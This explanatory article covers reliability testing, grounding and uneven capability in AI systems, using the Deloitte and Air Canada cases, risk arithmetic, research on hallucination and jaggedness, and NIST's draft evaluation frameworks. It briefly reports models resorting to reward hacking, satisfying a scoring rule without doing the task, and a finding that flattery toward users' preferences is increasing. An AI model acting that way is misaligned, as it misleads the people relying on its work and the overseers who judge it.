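# Reliability testing and grounding for AI in high-stakes settings

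## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

A system's reliability is how dependably it performs its intended function under stated conditions over a stated period. Engineers have long measured it for aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, draft legal documents or advise clinicians need to measure it too, because systems that usually work well still make errors, some of them expensive or dangerous. Reliability testing measures how often and how badly a system fails at the tasks an organisation gives it. Grounding ties the system's output to identified sources or outside checks so that people can verify it.

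### Two failures

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page review of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The consulting firm Deloitte was paid A$440,000 to write the review. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press (2025) that he had found up to 20 errors in it, the first being a book attributed to a law professor who never wrote it. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, a quotation from a Federal Court judge was also made up, and the review attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment that has no such paragraphs.

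The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the review, had allowed Deloitte to use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and the firm confirmed that this had likely contributed to the errors. The department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte stood by its findings but admitted in a letter of apology that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

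In the other case, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to Air Canada's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline then refused the reduction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

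Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, usually reported as average accuracy, and neither case shows a lack of it. Most of the chatbot's answer was right, since Air Canada does offer bereavement fares and the link led to the correct page. Generative AI can format a citation, which is presumably why Deloitte's staff used it for that. But Moffatt and the department had no assurance that the next answer would also be right.

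High average accuracy is not enough to show that an AI system is reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems with equal accuracy. One fails on the same identifiable tasks every time, so its owner can send those tasks to a person. The other fails on different tasks each run, so its owner cannot do this. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a system that never errs would be perfectly consistent. For any system that does err, accuracy alone does not establish whether it is reliable.

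### The three parts of a reliability claim

To rely on the claim "This assistant is 97% accurate", a person would need to know what counted as an error, who was asking and what they asked. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. The table shows all three parts for an invented hospital assistant and for a real case that Pan and colleagues worked out from road tests of self-driving cars.

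| | Drug-dosage assistant (invented) | Self-driving cars in California (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Answer nurses' questions about drug doses | Drive on public roads under the state's testing rules |
| Failure | A dose, unit or interval that departs from the hospital's approved drug list; a missing warning about kidney disease; any answer taken from an outdated list | A disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode |
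| Operating envelope | Nurses on adult wards, typing in English, about drugs on the current list; no children, no chemotherapy | Public roads, December 2017 to November 2019, four companies |
| Evidence | 500 real past questions, with two pharmacists marking the answers; after launch, a monthly check of live answers | 479 disengagements, set against the miles driven |

How reliable a system appears depends heavily on how failure is defined. California counts disengagements, which are not the same as crashes, and a hazard that nobody reacts to produces no disengagement, so the count can miss some of the most dangerous moments. Raw counts can also mislead because they ignore distance driven. Waymo had 224 disengagements and its rival Zoox had only 58, but Waymo drove so much further that its rate was lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles compared with Zoox's 0.593.

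Two choices in Pan and colleagues' definition are debatable for the dosage assistant. First, they would count it as a success when the assistant declines to answer and refers the nurse to a pharmacist, provided the information really was insufficient. That seems right for safety, but a hospital would also want to track how often it happens, since an assistant that refers every question is useless. Second, they would count a correct dose as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. The argument for this is that a correct answer from an outdated list is luck, and the list will be wrong about some other drug. But unsound reasoning is hard to detect because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a generative system's fluent explanation may be a reconstruction after the fact. In practice, the hospital can more easily check which list the assistant consulted than how it reasoned.

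Evidence of reliability holds only while the conditions in the envelope stay materially the same, so a new model version, a reworded instruction or a revised drug list means retesting whatever the change affects.

### Four dimensions, and risk

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control assess their systems. They found four recurring dimensions of reliability, which they broke down into twelve metrics for AI.

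- Consistency: repeated runs of the same request give the same result.
- Robustness: performance holds when wording, formats or tools change in ways that should not matter.
- Predictability: the system's confidence tells its users when it is likely to be wrong.
- Bounded severity: when the system does fail, the harm stays within limits its owner can accept.

Pan and colleagues add two more for systems that act or keep a memory: whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and constrain the system over time. Not every use needs all of these. A dosage assistant needs to be consistent, but a brainstorming tool that produced identical ideas on every run would be of little help.

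Severity, meaning how much harm a failure does, is separate from how often failures happen. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with two file-management agents, systems that take actions with tools instead of only answering in text. Both complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder. The other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. Both Rabanser and colleagues and Pan and colleagues combine frequency and severity in the classical formula for risk:

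risk ≈ P(failure) × E[severity | failure]

The second term is the average harm of the failures that do occur. Because the two terms are multiplied, a more accurate system can be riskier than a less accurate one. Suppose a hospital scores harm at 1 point for an error that delays a nurse by a minute and 100 points for a tenfold overdose. Assistant A gets 980 of 1,000 questions right; of its 20 failures, 16 are one-minute delays and 4 are tenfold overdoses. Its average harm is (16 × 1 + 4 × 100) / 20 = 20.8 points, and its risk is 0.02 × 20.8 = 0.416 points per question. Assistant B gets 950 right, but all 50 of its failures are one-minute delays, so its risk is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points per question, about an eighth of A's.

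The result depends on the severity weights. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. With those weights, A's risk is 0.008 and B's is 0.0125, which reverses the ranking. Any scale a hospital would endorse would treat four overdoses as worse than 34 extra minor delays, which is a reason for each organisation to set its own weights before it sees any results.

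Averages also hide rare, severe failures. Pan and colleagues observe that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint that allows no deterioration. Similarly, the US aviation regulator sets a separate target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

### Why fluent text can be false

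Most AI systems that organisations now want to test contain a language model. Developers train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, the model computes which continuations are likely, then the system adds one of them to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Later training makes the model follow instructions and reduces its errors, but the basic loop has no step that looks up facts.

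Hallucinations, false or unsupported statements presented as fact, follow partly from this procedure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction training would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true. A model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. It can learn to do this where the text has a regular pattern, as in grammar or spelling. But birthdays have no pattern, so for each person 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

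The bound does not cover a finished product after its later training, but the behaviour persists. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain by declining to answer or passing the question to a person.

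Academic references list author, title, year and page numbers in a fixed order that appears very often in training text. The details themselves are arbitrary, like a person's birthday, and any particular combination of them may appear once or never. A model can therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference to a book that nobody wrote, and what Rudge discovered in the Deloitte review fits that description.

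Grounding is the main remedy. In a common form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them. A simpler form would be to look up every reference in a library catalogue. But an answer can cite the right source and still be wrong. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page, which contradicted its answer. Anyone checking a grounded answer has to check separately whether the cited source supports the statement and whether the statement is true.

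### The whole system is the thing to test

An AI system in use consists of a model, the instructions it runs under, the documents and tools it draws on, and the people who use it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current. A technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. An engineer who examined the search function, the language model and the technician separately might find no fault in any of them.

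The Deloitte case followed the same pattern. The department had approved AI only for analyzing code, but Deloitte's staff also used it for two other tasks. Even a thorough test of the tools on code would have provided no evidence about citations. The firm's own review, the last safeguard, also failed. A test that covers only the model leaves out most of the places where these failures happened.

How much testing is enough depends on the stakes. A setting is high-stakes when errors are severe, irreversible or hard to notice. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift, which could kill someone. Moffatt's loss was modest, but the flights were over by the time the airline refused the claim, so nobody could undo the purchase.

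Errors that are hard to notice deserve more attention than they get. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wording predicted errors only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact share of unhedged errors will not transfer to other systems, since it ranged from 61% to 83% across the five models and stronger models exist, but a reader who relies on tone to spot mistakes will still miss most of them.

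Rudge caught the invented book because he knew the supposed author's field, which other readers may not know. The problem has recurred. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a A$166,000 Deloitte study for the government of Western Australia that also cited nonexistent sources. Public criticism began with a Reddit post. Journalists later found wrong sums in the appendix. For example, two costs add up to A$659 million, but the printed total is A$399 million. It is unclear whether AI produced the wrong sums.

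Stakes also depend on whether a person reviews an output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work first, but unacceptable when it acts alone. By that reasoning, the dosage assistant can be less reliable if a pharmacist reads each answer and catches the errors before a nurse acts on it.

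## Why does skill at one task not guarantee reliability at another?

AI systems often succeed at a very hard task but fail at one that most people would expect to be easier. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and released it in November 2026. The same month, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Uneven performance across tasks that look similar, or equally hard, to people is called jaggedness. The name comes from "jagged intelligence", a phrase that Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

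### The consultants' experiment

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on jaggedness in 2023 and described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. Some consultants did 18 realistic tasks about launching a new shoe, while the rest advised a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality than those without it. On the brand task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

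Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the second task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, so the 19 points do not measure how often consultants meet such tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model may well solve the brand problem. But both tasks were ordinary consulting work, and many consultants accepted a wrong answer in their own field.

### Gaps in the training text

A language model's training text covers some subjects far more fully than others. Researchers can measure one kind of gap that time causes. When experts change their minds about something, years of existing text give the old answer and little text gives the new one.

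*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on questions in medicine, law, policy and software whose accepted answers had reversed. All twelve scored at or near the maximum on long-settled reversals. Accuracy on recent reversals fell to 61% for the small model Qwen-7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was statistically significant for ten of the twelve models, although the recent questions may also have been somewhat harder.

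*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* supports the same conclusion. The study tested models on treatment advice that a new guideline had changed. Accuracy rose sharply only for models whose training text probably included the new guideline, and three of those scored over 90%. The study attributes the difference to newer training text, not model size. That is plausible, but the two models that lagged, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, were also older and generally weaker, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

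For the drug-dosage assistant in the previous section, a high score on long-established drugs would therefore be little evidence of reliability on a drug whose recommended dose changed last month. Questions about voting logistics may pose the same problem, since the rules differ from place to place and change between elections.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when scoring is quick and exact. A program can compare a sum with the right answer, run code against tests or check a formal proof line by line, but it can't score a letter to a grieving customer with the same certainty. Developers can therefore give a model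 far more practice at mathematics and coding than at most office work.

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, the programmer and blogger kruer (2026) argues that developers can now teach a model almost any specific task with a clear measure of success, but that the skill extends only to tasks very close to the ones in training. On other tasks, the model fails or resorts to reward hacking, satisfying the scoring rule without doing the job. Pure mathematics is the best case, according to kruer, because the statement of a theorem is already an exact specification, and mathematicians have often examined it for decades. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more effort than the work itself. In processor design, kruer estimates anecdotally that about three engineers write specifications and check designs for every one who designs.

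A model that is good at a familiar task can fail when the task changes, though small changes do not always cause failure. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 grade-school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants and tested four models on them, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o4-mini. The stronger models did well when only the wording changed. All four broke down when the instructions conflicted. They also did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that none existed.

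A milder version of kruer's argument partly fits these results. Practice on problems that always have an answer would teach a model to find answers, but much less about how to recognize when there is none. However, the same models reliably declined to answer when a problem left out essential information.

### How a high average hides local error

Uneven training text and uneven practice both make a system strong at some tasks and weak at others. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has modeled mathematically how this unevenness affects a user who knows only the system's average quality.

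The model places all the tasks in a field along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers follow a Brownian motion along the line, so the answers to two tasks a distance d apart differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance d. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but the answer can change noticeably even over a short distance along the line.

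The AI system has the correct answer at certain points, which Gans calls knowledge points. They lie scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task x that falls between two neighbouring knowledge points a and b, the system draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off an estimate. The expected squared error of that estimate is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

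The error is zero at a knowledge point and largest halfway between two. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8. The average error across a gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Long gaps also take up more of the line than short ones, so more tasks fall into them. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone whose safety limit is 6 metres would accept the bridge if they used the simple average but refuse it if they used the weighted one.

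If knowledge points are scattered randomly with density λ, the average gap between them has length 1/λ. Longer gaps contain more tasks, so the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), double the 1/(6λ) it would be if every gap had the average length.

An average score is still accurate if the test draws its questions in the same proportions as users' own tasks. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) overstates reliability if most of its questions come from areas that training covered well.

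A user who knows the correct average error still cannot tell from it which tasks are safe. In Gans's model, using the system on a task has a value of 1 − σ²(x)/q, and not using it has a value of 0. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch and low when stakes are high. A user who cannot see the local error, σ²(x), should adopt the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

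Suppose that λ is 1 and q is 0.25. The expected error is 1/3, so the average payoff is 1 − (1/3)/0.25 = −0.33, and the user should refuse the system. Another user can see σ²(x) for each task and uses the system only where it is below 0.25. Gans's formulas give this user an average payoff of about +0.26 from the same system, because the user knows where it fails and can avoid those tasks.

Gans treats progress in AI as an increase in λ. If the builders of the bridge double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but a walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Errors get smaller everywhere, but their unevenness relative to the average stays the same. *CritICL* (2026) offers some evidence that real failures also keep their pattern. It ranked the kinds of mistake that weak and strong models of the same family make, and the rankings correlated at 0.91 for the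 Qwen family and 0.88 for Llama. The rankings compare only the mix of mistakes, so the number of mistakes can still fall a great deal.

For an organisation with a fixed tolerance, the number matters more than the mix. In the example above, the user with a tolerance of 0.25 breaks even once λ reaches 4/3. Gans's model therefore implies that high-stakes users don't have to wait forever, but they need either a much better system than the headline score suggests they need or a way to see where the gaps are.

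The model is purely theoretical, and Gans chose its assumptions partly to keep the mathematics manageable. Real tasks do not lie on a line, and coverage is not equally dense everywhere. Gans notes that uneven density would mean some regions stay hard even for a very large system.

One small data set suggests that a model tends to fail on the same questions each time. For *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the pseudonymous blogger NinjaHawk (2026) put 2,336 exam-style questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and about 97% of the questions were either right every time or wrong every time, which implies that at least 4% were wrong on all four attempts. An organisation could in principle find such questions and route them to a person, but only if it tested the questions its own users ask.

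### Skills that a system has only partly learned

Gaps in coverage may be only part of the explanation. A system trained on a hard task may also incompletely learn the simpler skills that task depends on, as long division depends on subtraction. Nobody can list all the simpler skills in a large commercial model, let alone check each one. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, therefore built an artificial task in which every correct answer is known.

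In each round of the task, a small neural network sees a board made of four records. Each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The simpler skill is to add up the weights in each slot. The harder skill is to predict what kind of board will come next, and it works like this:

- The total in slot 1, in twelfths, determines the board's category. It is low at 12 or less, high at 24 or more, and neutral in between.
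- A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was.
- When the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

A good prediction therefore requires the slot-1 total and a memory of earlier boards. Tsiokos trained three networks on the prediction alone, without showing them the totals.

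On average, the networks' predictions were almost perfect. Tsiokos measured their distance from the true probabilities in bits, a unit of information, and the networks scored between 0.00007 and 0.00030, well below the pass mark of 0.01. Tsiokos then tested them on constructed histories, each with one high or low board followed by up to eight neutral ones. On these, the worst errors in predicted probability were 0.250, 0.255 and 0.256, against a limit of 0.02. The two sets of true probabilities are exactly 0.25 apart, so in the worst cases the networks did about as badly as if they had the switch in the wrong position. A predictor that ignored history had a smaller worst error, 0.188.

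These failures barely affected the average because such histories are rare. A neutral board comes up a quarter of the time, so the chance of eight in a row is about 1 in 65,000. Tsiokos later added long neutral runs to the training. The errors on long histories were then smaller, but none of the nine networks trained this way on the prediction alone met all the criteria.

Tsiokos also examined what the networks had learned about addition by fitting a simple classifier to their internal states. The classifier identified the slot-1 total on 97–98% of new boards. For the other four slots, which the prediction never uses, its accuracy was only 5–10%, down from 24–37% before training. The networks had learned the part of addition that their task rewarded. Even that part was imperfect near the boundaries between categories. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards had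 slot-1 totals within one twelfth of a boundary value.

Further experiments changed one factor at a time:

- Some networks had also learned to output the totals, mostly correctly, but did not use that output in their predictions. Connecting the two cut the number of misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 in the three networks to 117, 43 and 39.
- The form of the information mattered. Networks that received the exact totals as separate yes-or-no inputs misread at most 2 boards. With the same totals as plain numbers, they misread between 10 and 317.
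- Further training could destroy a skill. A network that added perfectly on all 1,555 test cases was right on only 393, 5 or 518 of them, depending on the run, after a single training step aimed at prediction alone.

The training data were the same within each comparison, so gaps in coverage cannot explain these differences. The loss of addition after one step also suggests that retesting after a model update should include tasks the update was not meant to affect.

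These networks had about 40,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, while the large language models behind commercial chatbots have billions. Tsiokos used one family of tasks and three runs per condition, and states that the constructed histories can be used to locate failures but not to estimate how common they are in normal use. Some failures remained even when the networks received perfect totals. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems learn their simpler skills in the same patchy way.

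### What people infer from one success

A model's uneven skill would do less harm if users could predict where it is weak. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make that prediction. It uses the term "human generalization function" for how a person's belief about whether a model will answer one question correctly changes after they see it answer another.

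In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants left their estimate unchanged. When they did generalise from one question to the other, they followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to predict. They were also more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer, with a predicted chance of 46%, compared with 32% after a right one.

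Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If users rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. If they rely on it only when they are 99% confident it is right, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, behind small models such as Alpaca at 0.392. The gap is narrow, the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the users' beliefs came from the predictive model rather than live participants. These results are modest evidence that a more capable model can mislead people about its limits when the stakes are high.

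Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will give it all the easier ones too, and will end up with a higher error rate than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic. In their data, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players swapping positions in a puzzle about a soccer match, then failed on an almost identically worded puzzle.

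Inferring skill at one task from skill at another works better for people than for AI models. According to a news article about the research, *Humans often misjudge and place too much trust in AI performance*, participants were fairly good at predicting how a person would do on a related question but poor at predicting how a model would. Rambachan explains in the article that "these language models don't show patterns of expertise like people would". For example, a student who can do multivariable calculus has almost always learned single-variable calculus first, but a language model may not have learned them in that order.

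Other experiments suggest that users treat an AI system as a single character with a general level of competence:

- In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next about 3 to 4 points more confident, even when the two tasks were unrelated.
- *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated and go on expecting it after seeing evidence to the contrary.
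- When participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the belief that skill at one task carries over to others as a fallacy of composition, in which people assume that what is true of one part is true of the whole. In its example, a hospital may assume that a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general, even though the model may fail on rarer diseases, unusual cases or scans from a different population of patients.

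### The case for a general ability

Trusting a model on one task because it is good at another is a mistake only if the two abilities are unrelated, and there is good evidence that many of AI models' abilities rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single statistical factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in language models' scores on standard benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses the same regularity to estimate a model's score on a benchmark from one number for the model's capability and another for the benchmark's difficulty. A buyer who knows that one model beats another on ten benchmarks can reasonably expect it to win on an eleventh.

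But that is a bet about rank, and reliability depends on the level of performance. Take five invented models and their percentage scores on two tasks:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Task B | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 38 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.9997, which is nearly perfect, yet model 5, the best at both tasks, still gets 62% of task B wrong. Anyone who had all ten scores could fit a line to them and predict that a sixth model scoring 100 on task A would get about 40 on task B. That warning is valuable, but it depends on someone having measured task B. An organisation that has seen only the task A scores can't make this prediction, and most organisations have no such measurements for their own tasks.

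A benchmark average also doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong. Lexin Zhou and colleagues try to predict this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales of demand, such as how much reasoning, attention or specialised knowledge it requires. It then works out how much of each demand a model can handle to predict whether the model will succeed on new questions. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were right about 88% of the time.

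Some of what looks jagged to people may therefore follow a pattern they are not used to looking for. A model's failure at a seemingly easy puzzle is less mysterious if the puzzle puts a heavy load on attention. This is a better answer to jaggedness than the correlation between benchmarks, because it concerns the individual question a user is about to ask.

Whether 88% is a good accuracy for ADeLe's predictions depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. About one in eight of ADeLe's predictions is wrong, which would be too many for drug doses. ADeLe could help a hospital decide which kinds of question to test most thoroughly, but the hospital would still have to test them.

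### How long known weaknesses last

Any list of things that AI does badly goes out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) measured how fast by repeating the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026, and counted the finding as expired if a fifth or less was left.

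| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; missing facts in the middle of a long document; inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Errors on questions that need two linked facts; invented names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models that grade answers favouring their own; praise that follows the user's preference; unevenly distributed "random" numbers |

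How often models invent citations, the fault in the Deloitte review, can vary greatly from one model to another. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same requests to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that both rarely made up references, though some other current models still invent them.

The expired weaknesses lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to a Russian news report (Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). The shortest-lived, a habit of reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, disappeared within about six weeks. The 16-month average does not apply to weaknesses in general, because Queen and Zou could calculate a lifespan only for those that had expired, and the other 28 had not. About 60% of the weaknesses were still visible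 two years after publication.

AI research moves at a similar pace, so its results are often old when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that the typical model in a published evaluation was 15.6 months old when the evaluation went online. Among evaluations from 2026, 69% concerned models at least a year old. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 article in PLOS One, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question, based on tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

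An organisation that reads about a weakness in a published study should therefore check whether its own system still has it before building a safeguard around it. It is riskier to assume that problems tend to go away with time, because Queen and Zou's trends describe models as a group, and a weakness that has expired overall can remain strong in a particular model. Their sample also consists of well-known weaknesses, which developers can train against. Developers are unlikely to train against a flaw that shows up only on one hospital's drug list, because nobody outside the hospital would know about it.

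## How should an organisation design tests for its own use?

Nobody outside a hospital knows its drug list, so the hospital itself has to find the flaws in its dosage assistant. Before testing, the hospital's pharmacists and nurses need to agree on what the assistant is for, what counts as a wrong answer and how much harm each kind of wrong answer could do.

### Why published scores are not enough

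Published scores on medical benchmarks help the hospital shortlist models, but they don't replace its own tests. Benchmark questions often circulate on the web, where developers collect training text, so a model's score may partly reflect answers it memorised in training.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data, meaning questions the developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version covers few datasets and tasks.

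Even a benchmark that hasn't leaked may measure the wrong thing. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, tested how ChatGPT answered voters' questions. Between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, the share of answers with a verifiable factual error fell from 8.2% to 0%. Yet ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of the queries about governors' races. It would have scored full marks on a benchmark that counted only false statements. Similarly, a dosage assistant could score full marks by stating every standard dose correctly, even if it never mentioned that patients with kidney disease may need a different one.

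NIST has drafted advice on automated benchmarks, in which a program puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers. As NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains, the draft, numbered AI 800-2 and released in January 2026, sorts its practices into three groups:

- defining the objectives of the evaluation and selecting benchmarks
- implementing and running the evaluation
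- analysing and reporting the results

It makes sense to choose the objective before the benchmark, because an organisation that starts from a popular benchmark tends to end up with whatever objective that benchmark serves. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and considers them most useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. Its draft concentrates on capability. Researchers at Princeton University commented on the draft and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective.

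### A framework for custom tests

NIST's other draft suits the hospital better. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered AI 200-2, is a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sets out its four stages, which the hospital might apply like this:

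| Stage | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide what it needs to know, such as whether nurses on adult wards can use the assistant without a pharmacist checking each answer |
| Define and construct | Choose what to measure and build the test |
| Apply and measure | Run the test on the assistant and mark the results |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Work out which conclusions the results support, and decide what to do |

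NIST calls the assessment itself a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of events and tools that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital, one event might be a run of 500 questions and another a rehearsal with nurses. A tool might be the pharmacists' marking sheet, or a program that compares each dose with the drug list. One block might cover dangerous errors and another needless referrals.

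The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the supplier gets all 500 questions and adjusts the assistant until it passes, the score will no longer predict how well the assistant answers new questions. The hospital should therefore give the supplier only some of the questions and keep the rest for the final test.

Marks, who advises companies on risk, would ask four questions before relying on any result: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions or limits affected them, and what it did not test. The last question is probably the easiest to forget, because a test report describes what the testers did.

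NIST released both documents as initial public drafts, so details may change. It took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and on AI 200-2 until 6 October 2026.

### Tasks, failures and severity

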